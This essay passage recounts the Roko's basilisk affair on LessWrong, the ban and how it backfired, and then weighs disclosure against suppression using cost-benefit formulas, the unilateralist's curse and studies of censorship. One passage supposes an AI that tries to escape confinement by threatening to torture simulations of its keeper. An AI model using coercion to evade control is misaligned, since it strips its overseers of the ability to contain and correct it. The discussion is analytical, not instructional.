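The argument requires all five premises to be true. Even if each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 3%, and several are much less likely than 50%. The post was therefore a false argument rather than an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, unless somebody could repair it.

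### The deletion

Yudkowsky replied that he did not usually talk like this but would make an exception. He continued, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot", and wrote part of what followed in capital letters. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only sufficiently detailed thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the blackmail. In the terms used above, detailed prediction could raise *p* above *q*.

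Eliezer Yudkowsky said he was banning the post so that it would not give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail against people foolish enough to think about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone that foolish knew enough detail, and was not sure that he did.

Within four hours he had removed the post and the whole discussion. In a notice left in their place, he wrote that the original had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He said this was enough to justify the deletion even if everything in the post was false, "which is hopefully the case". He also said he would remove any further comments on the topic.

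Roko deleted all his own posts and comments and left LessWrong, but Yudkowsky did not ban him. Roko came back briefly a few months later and said that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". He still gave the danger a probability of about 1 in 500.

Moderators enforced the topic ban by periodically removing discussions of the basilisk, which left whole pages of "comment deleted" notices. According to RationalWiki, these discussions were generally full of counterarguments. The comments under the original post had also included extensive refutations, so people who had already read the argument and been frightened by it lost the material most likely to calm them. RationalWiki also reports that people inside the Singularity Institute were discussing a similar idea before Roko posted, so the deletion could not have removed the idea from the community.

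### Yudkowsky's later explanation

In 2014 Yudkowsky gave a fuller account on Reddit. He wrote that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko and deleted the post. It had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about a benevolent AI. What worried him was the large class of similar arguments, one of which might turn out to work. He had been shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured would promptly put it on the public internet. He saw no possible benefit to anyone in reading such an argument, so it did not matter to him how probable it was. He compared posting it to painting Langford's deadly image on walls. (Since Roko had offered the argument as a warning about a design for AI, whether it really had no benefit is open to dispute.)

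Readers were wrong to infer that Yudkowsky accepted Roko's argument, but what he wrote in 2010 did little to prevent that mistake. His deletion notice shows that he hoped the argument was false, and his first reply already contained a defence against blackmail. But that reply also called Roko's idea "a genuinely dangerous thought" and didn't state that the argument was wrong. One commenter under Bensinger's post concluded that Yudkowsky must have been scared that somebody could develop the argument into a correct one. Yudkowsky later gave much the same account.

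Yudkowsky's rule for experts was stricter than the one he had applied to Roko. He thought that experts on potential information hazards should never discuss them, even to explain why a particular one fails, in case somebody else finds a way around the flaw. In 2014 he reluctantly described the main obstacles to the basilisk, but kept others to himself. This rule may be prudent for a weapon design, but when the supposed hazard is a bad argument, it stops the people best able to reassure frightened readers from doing so.

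Bensinger thought the ban was a bad strategy whether or not the argument could be repaired. If it seemed repairable, in his view, Yudkowsky should not have responded with a loud public scolding. If it didn't seem repairable, or no longer did, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to handle real hazards carefully. Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake".

### How the ban made the argument famous

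A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor wrote that LessWrong was censoring an idea too horrible to know, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The subject grew into its own article, and RationalWiki became the main public source on it for several years. LessWrong users could not correct RationalWiki's account on their own site. Some tried to discuss the matter there in hints, which probably did little to change the impression that they believed the idea.

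RationalWiki's editors took the basilisk for an argument in favour of Yudkowsky's AI programme, and their article still introduces it as a kind of Pascal's wager for donors. Bensinger found that such accounts never cite anyone who used it to ask for money. Other sites repeated the claim anyway, including Business Insider, which told readers that the moral was to help the robots or die.

Publicity about the basilisk peaked in 2014. In July, the magazine Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which described LessWrong users as "freaked out" by the basilisk and quoted a friend's remark that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". Auerbach did not establish how many users believed it. In November, the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk. Journalists who wanted to show that LessWrong took the argument seriously had little evidence except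 the moderation, and while the ban lasted, they could not easily find out what users thought.

LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own page about the basilisk, though moderators kept the right to delete poor discussions of it. By then the ban had become part of the basilisk's appeal. The popular-science site IFLScience later promoted it in a headline as a "banned thought experiment" that readers might regret reading about. In 2018 a shared joke about the basilisk brought Elon Musk and the singer Grimes together.

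The ban is a standard example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws more attention to it. A story about a torturing AI might have spread without the ban, but a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers gives some idea of how badly the ban failed to contain it. Almost three quarters of respondents knew what Roko's basilisk was. Of those who reported where they had read the argument, only about a fifth named Roko's post, and nearly as many named RationalWiki. Others had found it on Reddit or in the news, or had heard about it from friends.

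The same survey is the best evidence on whether LessWrong believed the argument. Of the 1,469 people who answered the question, 75 (5%) thought the argument was correct, and another 339 (23%) thought it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. The remaining 72% rejected it. The survey's organiser suspected that even 5% was too high, because a few percent of people will agree to almost anything in a survey, and eight of the 75 had also said they didn't know what the basilisk was.

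Believers gave the Singularity Institute's successor about $6,600, roughly 5% of the reported donations, so as a group they gave no more than would be expected from their numbers. The respondents were self-selected, and nobody checked their answers. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the basilisk dominated the community's thinking. They also suggest that a sizeable minority found some merit in the reasoning, and critics who mocked LessWrong for that were partly right.

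### A threat against the moderator

One user, waitingforgodel, tried to stop the deletions with a threat. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a post from late 2010, he explained that seven weeks earlier he had committed to raising existential risk (the chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its future) by 0.0001% each time LessWrong censored a post or comment. Yudkowsky had since deleted something, and waitingforgodel wrote that, as best he could estimate, he had carried out the threat 20 minutes later.

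He planned to send emails, and possibly make some phone calls, promoting a simple law he had thought of. He believed that conservatives would find it easy to support and that it would make the first superintelligent AI less likely to be safe. He would send another message after each deletion. He was also improving a program to detect deletions and building a website to list them as they happened.

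The user waitingforgodel denied that this was blackmail. He thought he was attaching a penalty to Yudkowsky's actions, as a state does when it fines people who drive without a seat belt, or a forum's moderator does when he threatens to ban people who post what he considers dangerous. He asked readers to imagine that the delete button itself slightly raised the risk of extinction, and to hope that Yudkowsky would use it appropriately.

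Other users were appalled. One multiplied a millionth by the world's population and calculated that waitingforgodel had killed an average of about 6,790 people over a deleted blog post. Others pointed out that this left out everyone who would never be born. A user who also disliked the censorship, and had been upvoting waitingforgodel's comments, told him that the traditional way to get back at censors was to spread the forbidden material. Waitingforgodel replied that he really thought he had no other options.

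Yudkowsky refused to give in because he thought the only correct response was to ignore the increase. Another participant argued that even blocking waitingforgodel from the site would be a mistake, because a troll would enjoy the reaction, while ignoring this silly person would discourage future ones.

That is the policy of never yielding to blackmail, applied to a real blackmailer who could communicate his threats. By his own account, waitingforgodel acted anyway, but the policy gave nobody else a reason to copy him. The episode also shows that a ban on a speculative danger can provoke people into trying to create other dangers. But nobody could check the figure of 0.0001%, and it is hard to see how its author could have measured the effect of an email so precisely.

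### The information-hazard clause

In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote down the informal rules he had been using to moderate. His Deletion Policy included a rule on violence and a clause on information hazards. The clause used the example of an episode of the children's television programme *Pokémon*, which contained a pattern of flashing red and blue light that could set off epileptic seizures. According to the policy, 685 children went to hospital, most of them after seeing the flashes in news reports about the episode.

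The story is a vivid example of well-meaning people spreading a hazard by reporting on it, but its second half is probably untrue. Two readers looked for support and found none. One of them quoted an account in which the flashes filled the screen at about 6:51 p.m. and ambulances had taken 618 children to hospital by 7:30. The news reports came later that evening. Some stations did replay the sequence, and more children fell ill, but if both totals are right, the reports can account for at most 67 of the 685 cases, or about a tenth. The account also attributed many cases to mass hysteria. On that view, the news partly spread fear of the flashes, which would make the story a better parallel to the basilisk than its author intended.

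Another reader complained that the clause excluded harm to mental health and so did not seem to cover the basilisk, the one information hazard LessWrong was known for. Somebody replied that a true basilisk would not be a mental-health risk, or not only that, because the knowledge itself would endanger even a perfectly rational person. On this reading, the clause might cover Roko's argument if the argument worked, but not the nightmares that Yudkowsky gave as his first reason for the deletion.

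It made little practical difference, because the policy also allowed moderators to delete "topics we have asked people to stop discussing". One user observed that this clause made the other entries more or less redundant. He preferred it to a clause on information hazards alone, because a rule that topics are removed when Yudkowsky says so is at least unambiguous. The clause also meant moderators did not have to show that a banned topic was hazardous. The user who had raised the complaint said he would stop there because of the censorship, and offered to edit his comment if he had already written too much.

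### Who was hurt

The first report of distress came from Roko's own post, which said that one person at the Singularity Institute had been so worried by the idea that they had "terrible nightmares". This person wished to remain anonymous and evidently knew of the idea before Roko published it. In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky wrote that some readers had suffered psychological damage, but he gave no number or details.

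Later accounts of the episode became more dramatic. A newspaper reported a rumour that one reader had had a nervous breakdown, and by 2021 Wikipedia said that Yudkowsky himself had spoken of breakdowns among "some readers". A former Wikipedia administrator checked the cited sources and found that none supported the claim. He thought the breakdown stories probably all went back to Roko's remark about nightmares.

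Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, wrote that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that everyone seemed to know exactly whom it affected, and how, without knowing any such people. His scepticism is a good reason to doubt that there was mass panic, but some people did report being upset. In the discussion of waitingforgodel's threat, several users wrote that they regretted reading the argument, and one called it the only thing he knew that he wished he did not. RationalWiki's editors received emails from LessWrong readers who could not stop worrying about the basilisk, although they knew it was silly, and could not discuss it on LessWrong. One editor started the wiki's article because he could not keep answering them one by one. He later wrote that the emails had stopped. This is weak evidence that open discussion helped, because the readers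 may have gone elsewhere or lost interest.

The only numbers come from the 2016 survey. About 9% of respondents said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and another 12% said they had, but only because they worried about everything. Of the 804 people who gave a length of time for their longest period of worrying, 711 chose an hour or less and 13 chose a month or more, including four who had worried for years. These answers are rough, since more than twice as many people gave a length of time as had reported any anxiety. People with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were especially likely to have worried. Autism made much less difference, contrary to the remark in Slate.

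Part of the distress came from the ban itself. One user read Roko's post when it appeared and did not take it seriously. He later saw a mention that it had been censored, concluded that people he respected thought it dangerous, and then suffered what he called "severe mental trauma". He blamed much of his trouble on isolation and existing depression, and urged the community to take its mental health more seriously in general. Other users avoided the argument because of Yudkowsky's reaction, and some were glad that he had spared them.

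People who had not read the post could judge its danger only by other people's reactions. One of them compared the number of users who had read the argument and thought it dangerous with the number who had dismissed it, and supported the ban. Another objected that these readers' judgments were not independent, since Roko seemed to have regretted his post after talking to Yudkowsky. Roko then confirmed that the two had discussed it by email. A moderator's fear had thus become evidence of the danger, and under the ban nobody could examine the argument on the site to see whether that fear was justified.

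The most serious case became widely known in 2025, when the New York Times described Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with an offshoot of the rationalist community known as the Zizians, as preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had written that she came to believe a coalition of hostile AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world. Roko, by contrast, had imagined a benevolent AI that punished people for doing too little.

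Yudkowsky had worried about variants of the argument, and hers shows that a variant can take hold of someone even if it is no sounder than the original. It does not show that the basilisk caused her troubles, or that a stricter ban would have prevented them. Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, pointed to a much broader influence on the Zizians, the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody. She thought this belief already went part of the way toward the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

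## Weighing disclosure against silence

Yudkowsky's ban failed to contain the basilisk, but moderators may still be right to delete some other post. The strongest argument for deletion compares the harm that a post is likely to add with what people lose if it disappears. By this reasoning, moderators should suppress a post when

*p* × *H* × *s* > *B* + *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the idea is dangerous, meaning that it works and somebody would use it or suffer from it. *H* is the harm in that case, and *s* is the share of the harm that this post adds to what would have happened anyway. On the other side, *B* is the benefit of discussing the idea, and *C* is the downside of suppressing it, including the moderators' time and any loss of trust among users.

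Suppose someone posts a way to make a popular AI model help with attacks on hospital computers. The moderators think there is a 10% chance that the method works and that criminals would use it. If so, the attacks would do $50 million of damage, 40% of which would not happen without this post. The expected harm from leaving it up is 0.1 × $50 million × 0.4 = $2 million. Deleting it would lose discussion worth $300,000, mostly because other people might find ways to block the method, and would cost another $200,000. On these made-up figures the moderators should delete the post, because the expected harm from leaving it up is greater than the $500,000 lost by deleting it.

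Now suppose the method has been on another forum for a month, so that this post adds only 5% of the harm. The expected harm falls to $250,000 and the moderators should leave the post up. The break-even point is 10% of the harm.

But the benefit may fall too. If the people who could block the method have already read about it elsewhere, another discussion might be worth only $30,000. The right side is then $230,000, which again narrowly favors deletion. Showing that attackers already have the information is therefore not enough, because defenders may have it too. The benefit stops mattering only when the share is very small. At 1%, the expected harm is $50,000, which is less than the cost of deletion alone.

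### How much one post adds

Lewis and colleagues give biologists advice that helps with estimating *s*. When an attack takes several pieces of information, the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, and it may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result. Information is also more hazardous if it can replace something attackers lack, such as money or equipment, and it can become more hazardous if a technique gets cheaper.

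Nonlinear, an organisation that starts projects meant to benefit the long-term future, summarised other writing on the subject for its staff. One approach it describes is to consider how large an effect the information could have and how many people know it or soon will. If the information could have a large effect but is widely known or soon will be, restricting what people do with it makes more sense than hiding it. Governments can outlaw building nuclear weapons, for example, even though the basic method is no longer secret.

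Experts can underestimate *s* because they forget how little other people know. According to Nonlinear's notes, it had long been possible to poison capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, but people began doing it all at once after the idea received publicity. An amateur who has a worrying idea after a day's thought may wrongly assume that every expert has already had it and thinks it harmless. Florian Dorner replied in a comment on the notes that the experts might have had the idea and agreed not to publicise it.

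*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes what Bostrom would call an attention hazard. A team had assembled the horsepox virus from commercially made DNA. Specialists already knew it was possible, but news articles explained the implications for deadly viruses to everyone else. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argues that each link to a public hazard seems nearly harmless but contributes to a tragedy of the commons. He deliberately left the citations out of his own paragraph about hazardous material on the internet.

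The inequality can hide harm that sites could prevent by acting together. Suppose ten websites carry the same dangerous instructions, and an attacker will keep looking until he finds a copy. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so *s* is close to zero for each site and all ten can justify leaving the instructions up. Deleting all ten copies would prevent the whole harm, but a moderator who controls one site cannot do that alone. This is a good reason for Esvelt's proposal that authors, reviewers, editors and journalists adopt common norms of caution.

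### When discussion seems to have no benefit

Yudkowsky saw no upside in reading about the basilisk, so "its probability of being true was irrelevant", as LessWrong's page on *Roko's basilisk* quotes him. He is right if *B* and *C* are both zero, because any probability above zero then makes the left side larger.

But the argument holds only if suppression is free. In the hospital example, suppose that discussion is worthless but deletion still costs $200,000. The harm at stake is $50 million × 0.4 = $20 million. Deletion is then worthwhile only if *p* is above 1%, so the moderators still have to estimate *p*.

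The case for deletion also depends on how well deletion works. Let *w* be the share of the added harm that deletion prevents, so the left side becomes *p* × *H* × *s* × *w*. If the author reposts the text elsewhere and deletion prevents only half the harm, the threshold for *p* rises from 1% to 2%. If deletion attracts people who would otherwise never have seen the post, *w* is negative. Then no probability of danger can justify deletion, and deleting a more dangerous idea does more harm. The ban on the basilisk had drawbacks and was ineffective, so the argument fails in the case for which Yudkowsky made it.

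Estimating *w* in advance is hard because people mostly hear about censorship that fails. A commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* made this point, and said that a bot on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Another commenter doubted that active users would stay unaware for long if nobody ever replied to them. Silent removal is probably more likely to work than an angry public ban, but it is also the hardest kind of censorship for users to challenge.

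Moderators should also hesitate to assume that discussion has no benefit, since it can help establish whether the danger is real. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, so they withheld its genetic sequence. This also limited the number of laboratories that could look for an antitoxin. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, their results contradicted the earlier findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins, according to Lewis and colleagues. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to discover that the toxin was less dangerous than it first appeared.

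Even the basilisk may have had some use. Another commenter on the misconceptions post imagined an AI that tries to talk its way out of confinement by threatening to torture simulations of its keeper. A keeper who already knew the argument would be less likely to panic, though both this benefit and the basilisk's danger were speculative.

Counting the unknown variants Yudkowsky worried about raises *p*, because it is more likely that some variant works than that Roko's version does. But it lowers *s*, because somebody would still have to find the variant and might have found it without reading Roko's post.

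### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

The inequality gives strange results when *H* is very large. If an idea has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected harm is eight deaths, and few forum threads obviously do enough good to outweigh that. If the calculation includes everyone who might live in the future, a far smaller probability gives the same expected harm. Bostrom wrote that the stakes in human extinction can justify substantial concern even about very unlikely and remote risks, although he did not think the risks he had listed were clearly unlikely or remote.

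Almost any post might have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm, so a moderator who deleted posts on that basis would have to delete nearly everything. Even a thread about prime numbers might give somebody the missing step in a dangerous program. But the moderator can also imagine equally remote harms from deleting the thread, which might have helped a reader notice a fatal flaw in the design of a future AI. The two possibilities cancel out if they have the same probability and stakes, but if the moderator thinks of only one, the decision depends on which one came to mind.

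American courts have faced a similar problem. In 1950 Judge Learned Hand heard an appeal by Communist Party leaders convicted of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*, he asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified restricting speech. The government had offered no evidence that a revolution was close, as another encyclopedia's entry on *Dennis v. United States* notes. But a revolution would be so grave that Hand could uphold the convictions anyway, and the Supreme Court upheld them too.

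The judge Richard Posner later proposed a fuller cost-benefit formula for free speech. Rubenfeld (2002), in *A reply to Posner*, objected that this view would allow any activity only if its benefits at least equalled its costs, so speech would get no special protection. Hammer (1988), in *Free Speech and the "Acid Bath"*, thought such analysis could help judges who fully recognised its limits. Forum moderators do not owe speech constitutional protection, but they can make the same mistake with remote dangers.

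Unlikely catastrophes can matter, but a moderator needs some evidence that the catastrophe is more likely if the post stays up than if it comes down. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus, and that the altered virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, people had a specific reason to fear that somebody could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine in the same way. The benefit of publishing was also specific, since some experts credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues thought a catastrophe of this size called for better reasons to publish than the botulinum toxin did, and people who disagree with them about mousepox can argue from the reported experiment.

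### The unilateralist's curse

On a forum, several people may know about the same hazard and any of them can post it, whereas the argument so far has assumed that one person decides. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction. He told nobody, and correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

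*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives disclosing hazardous information as a possible example of the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate of the act's value decides for everyone, so harmful acts happen too often.

In their model, each person sees the true value of posting plus a random error, and posts if the result is positive. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, so nobody is biased on average. Suppose that posting is truly bad by one standard deviation, which is the typical size of an error. One person will then wrongly think it good about 16% of the time. The probability that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is

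1 − 0.84ᴺ

This is about 58% for five people and 82% for ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or careless. The average of the ten estimates is probably close to the truth, but it has no effect on what happens.

When posting is a good idea, the unilateralist's curse does no damage, because a few people can be too cautious as long as somebody posts. Mistakes that people can undo also do less damage. Other users can answer a bad argument the same afternoon, but they cannot make readers forget a working recipe for a weapon.

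Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, accepted the model but thought that institutions often already solve the problem. His *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong thought individuals needed to take the curse seriously when society has no such safeguards, as with rare catastrophes, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he thought future AI belonged to all three categories.

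### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to do this.

The most obvious way to decide whether to disclose an idea is for everyone who knows about it to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may still disagree afterwards, and they may not know who else knows. Telling more people about the idea to get their views also adds to the risk.

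People can also correct for the curse privately. The winner of an auction tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize, so a bidder who knows this will bid less than her own estimate. Similarly, an author can ask what it would mean if she were the only person who wanted to post. In one version of the model, where values and errors both have a standard deviation of one, two people should each post only if the apparent value is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

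*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* examines this correction more closely. A scientist who thinks a paper is worth publishing reasons that her choice matters only if nobody else publishes it. In that case the others must think it harmful, so she should stay silent. But if everyone reasons this way, their silence is no evidence of what they think, and she should trust her own judgment after all. People who favour publication can escape this circle by publishing only some of the time, at random.

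Suppose fifteen people can each choose to publish a paper, and each person's impression of whether it is good or harmful is right 75% of the time. If the paper is equally likely to be good or harmful and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, someone with a favourable impression should publish about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then comes out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression and about 2% if the fifteen take a majority vote.

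Voting works so well because it uses everyone's estimate instead of the highest one. In the model with five people, a majority vote lowers the chance of a harmful post from 58% to about 3%. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest following existing laws and customs that prevent people from acting alone, or imagining how a vote would go when holding one is impossible. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias, but it would not protect against that person's mistakes. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that people who lose a vote can still believe the majority is wrong.

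In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines with broad support.

It is less clear who should vote. If only the people able to post the information vote, that leaves out anyone who thought the research too dangerous to do and so never learned how, as well as the people the information might hurt.

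### When any one moderator can delete

The same mathematics applies when one person alone can stop something. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution. Davis (2020) applied the point to forums in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*. A reviewer who blocks a post that all the other reviewers think is fine is acting alone, just like an author who posts against everyone else's advice.

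Suppose a post is good by one standard deviation, and any of five moderators can delete it. Each moderator wrongly thinks it harmful about 16% of the time, so the post gets deleted about 58% of the time. With ten moderators, this rises to about 82%. The following table uses the same model to compare some deletion rules for posts that are good or harmful by one standard deviation.

| Rule | Harmful posts that stay up | Good posts that moderators delete |
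|---|---|---|
| One moderator decides | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can delete | 0.01% | 58% |
| A majority of five must agree | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 58% | 0.01% |

A majority vote catches far more harmful posts than a single moderator and deletes far fewer good ones. Letting any one of five moderators delete a post catches nearly all the harmful posts that a majority would miss, but it also deletes more than half of the good ones. This could be worthwhile for instructions that might kill thousands of people, but it would be a very bad rule for ordinary arguments about AI. In practice, an author can often publish a rejected post on another forum, so the rule may suppress fewer posts, both good and harmful, than the table shows.

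Davis was suspicious of people who cite the curse to justify censorship, and thought some of them were really protecting the power of an interest group. He suggested that votes on posts could replace much of this censorship. For example, if one user wrongly decided to publish somebody's home address, the others would vote the post down. A commenter replied that downvotes do not make the address secret again, though other users learn from them not to post one. Another noted that experts may recognise a hazard that ordinary voters miss. The experts would then have to explain the danger to win the vote, and their explanation might spread the hazardous information.

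### Groups that share information and biases

All these figures depend on people making independent mistakes, but members of a forum often read the same writers, have the same friends and work for the same few organisations. If five of them always made the same error, there would be no curse, because either all of them would want to post or none would. Voting would not help either, because asking five people would be the same as asking one, and they would approve the harmful post 16% of the time.

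A shared bias is worse than independent errors. Suppose everyone on the forum overrates a certain kind of post by one standard deviation, in addition to making independent errors. Each person will then approve the harmful post half the time, and so will the majority. If everyone is instead equally biased towards secrecy, a majority will delete the good post half the time. Bostrom and colleagues accept that voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent.

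A commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. A simple count would make anyone who disagrees with him a unilateralist. But if the other 10% follow many different gurus and all think he is wrong, their agreement may be better evidence than the majority's. The alarm about the basilisk was partly like this, since some readers thought it dangerous mainly because Yudkowsky did.

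The post argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, such as loyalty to friends and fear of losing funding, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might not have worked well in the past. For example, most of the people who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought it wrong to do so, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and suggest that the pressure to conform has weakened in science, where people now win prizes for being original.

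The Ellsberg case shows another limit of the model, which assumes that everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about how to get it. As another commenter pointed out, many of those who kept the papers secret had been involved in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence about the public interest. Similarly, if a post criticises a forum's managers, its author has little reason to defer to them about whether it is too dangerous to publish.

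Deferring to others makes most sense when they want the same outcome, have seen the relevant evidence and have formed their opinions independently. On a small forum, one competent outsider may be more useful to an author than several colleagues who learned the subject from the same person. The commenter who wrote about the gurus advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". An author can do this by withholding a post that most reviewers consider dangerous while continuing to argue that they are wrong. A topic ban prevents the author from making that argument on the forum, so reviewers are less likely to hear the independent opinions they need for their next vote to be worth following.

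## What suppression costs a community

The $200,000 cost of deleting a post in the hospital example was made up, and nobody has measured the real cost for an AI-risk forum. Researchers have studied some of the harms that critics of deletion complain about, but mostly under the Chinese government and on large social networks. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) reports that evidence on the effects of censorship is limited, and that there is less of it from democracies than from autocracies.

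### Drawing attention to the idea

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million because his online archive of 12,000 pictures of the Californian coast included one of her house. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. Over the following month, more than 420,000 people visited the site. The usual explanation of this "Streisand effect" is that people want information more once they know somebody is keeping it from them, but they also learn from the dispute where to find it.

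Suppression typically backfires much less than it did in famous cases like this one. Researchers who compared banned books in the United States with similar books reported in 2025 that a ban raised circulation by 12% on average.

The effect probably also depends on how easily people can pass the information on. In 2007 a group of companies demanded that websites remove a 16-byte key that helped people decrypt HD DVDs, and within a month the key was on more than 280,000 pages and some T-shirts. It fit on one line, so anyone could copy it. The basilisk can also be explained in a sentence or two, unlike a long technical method.

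Censorship can backfire even when it makes nobody curious. In an interview with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the political scientist Margaret Roberts said that obvious censorship can give people a reason to learn how to get around it. She and Will Hobbs published a study of this in 2018, based on the Chinese government's sudden block of Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. In their sample of posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China, the average number of daily users fell from 6,368 to 3,376. Instagram lost almost half of these users and did not attract new ones, so there was no Streisand effect.

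But the 53% who stayed needed a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through another country, and with it they could also reach every other blocked site. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. New Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600% that day, and views of blocked Wikipedia pages rose, including pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked, so the protests probably don't explain the increase. The new Twitter users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did.

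Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". They expect it when censorship is sudden, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and evading the block is unlikely to be punished. The ban on the basilisk met these conditions fairly well. It came within hours, and LessWrong's moderators could not punish anyone for reading another site. A user who went to RationalWiki to read about the basilisk also found its editors' other criticisms of LessWrong.

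### When quiet suppression works

Most people do not search very hard for information. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that before China blocked Instagram, about 0.026% of mainland internet users tweeted on a given day, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked. A VPN was cheap and easy to install, but that small inconvenience and the Chinese alternatives to Twitter kept nearly everyone off the site.

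The best evidence comes from an experiment in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019), which tested whether students in Beijing would read uncensored news if they could. Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 university students and gave a random group of those without a VPN a free 18-month subscription to a good one. Only 55% of those given just the subscription activated it, whereas 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated that within a week. Fewer than 5% of the students who actively used the VPN regularly read foreign news sites.

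Fear does not seem to have been the main reason. Chen and Yang also sent some students newsletters about foreign news sites, with little effect. They then sent four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer from the Chinese edition of the New York Times. Students who had activated the VPN then spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on that site, and the increase lasted after the payments stopped. They had apparently underestimated what they were missing. At the end of the experiment, about 23% of students given both the VPN and the encouragement paid to keep their access.

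Students who could ignore a blocked site for months could also take an interest in one because they noticed the block. In April 2016, some realised that the government had blocked The Economist over its coverage of China's leaders, and they spent significantly more time reading it.

For a forum, this suggests that a quiet deletion is most likely to work on material that readers would not have looked for, which may well include a dry post about a weakness in some piece of software. Readers would look for a post about an idea too terrible to discuss, particularly on a site whose members enjoy strange arguments. A forum also has much less power than China's government to inconvenience people. It cannot block other websites, so if a copy exists elsewhere, a reader who knows what to search for may find it in seconds.

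### The cases nobody hears about

Lists of Streisand effects include only the attempts at suppression that backfired, so they can't show how often suppression fails. Suppose moderators quietly delete 1,000 posts, and ten of the deletions cause a scandal. Someone who later collects famous examples will find only those ten and may conclude that suppression never works, even though it failed just 1% of the time. Researchers face a related difficulty because they usually cannot see content after a site removes it, as Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) noted in *You Can't Stay Here*.

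Moderators can overestimate how much harm their deletions prevent. Most forum posts get little attention, so a deletion that caused no controversy may have prevented nothing. If moderators delete 1,000 posts and 950 of them would have had only a handful of readers anyway, their record looks much better than it is. Judging a deletion's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the post had stayed up.

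*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers. It used Google searches and Wikipedia page views to measure whether the public was looking for them elsewhere, with influencers who were banned later as the comparison group. Twelve months after a ban, attention was down by an estimated 63% on Google and 43% on Wikipedia. Wikipedia views rose at first, so measurements taken after only a week might have suggested a Streisand effect.

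This result is more striking because the researchers found the bans through news shared on Reddit. The public had heard about these bans, so the Streisand effect should have been strongest there. Scandals often preceded the bans, which makes the bans' own effect harder to isolate, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a scandal would tend to raise attention and so lead them to underestimate that effect.

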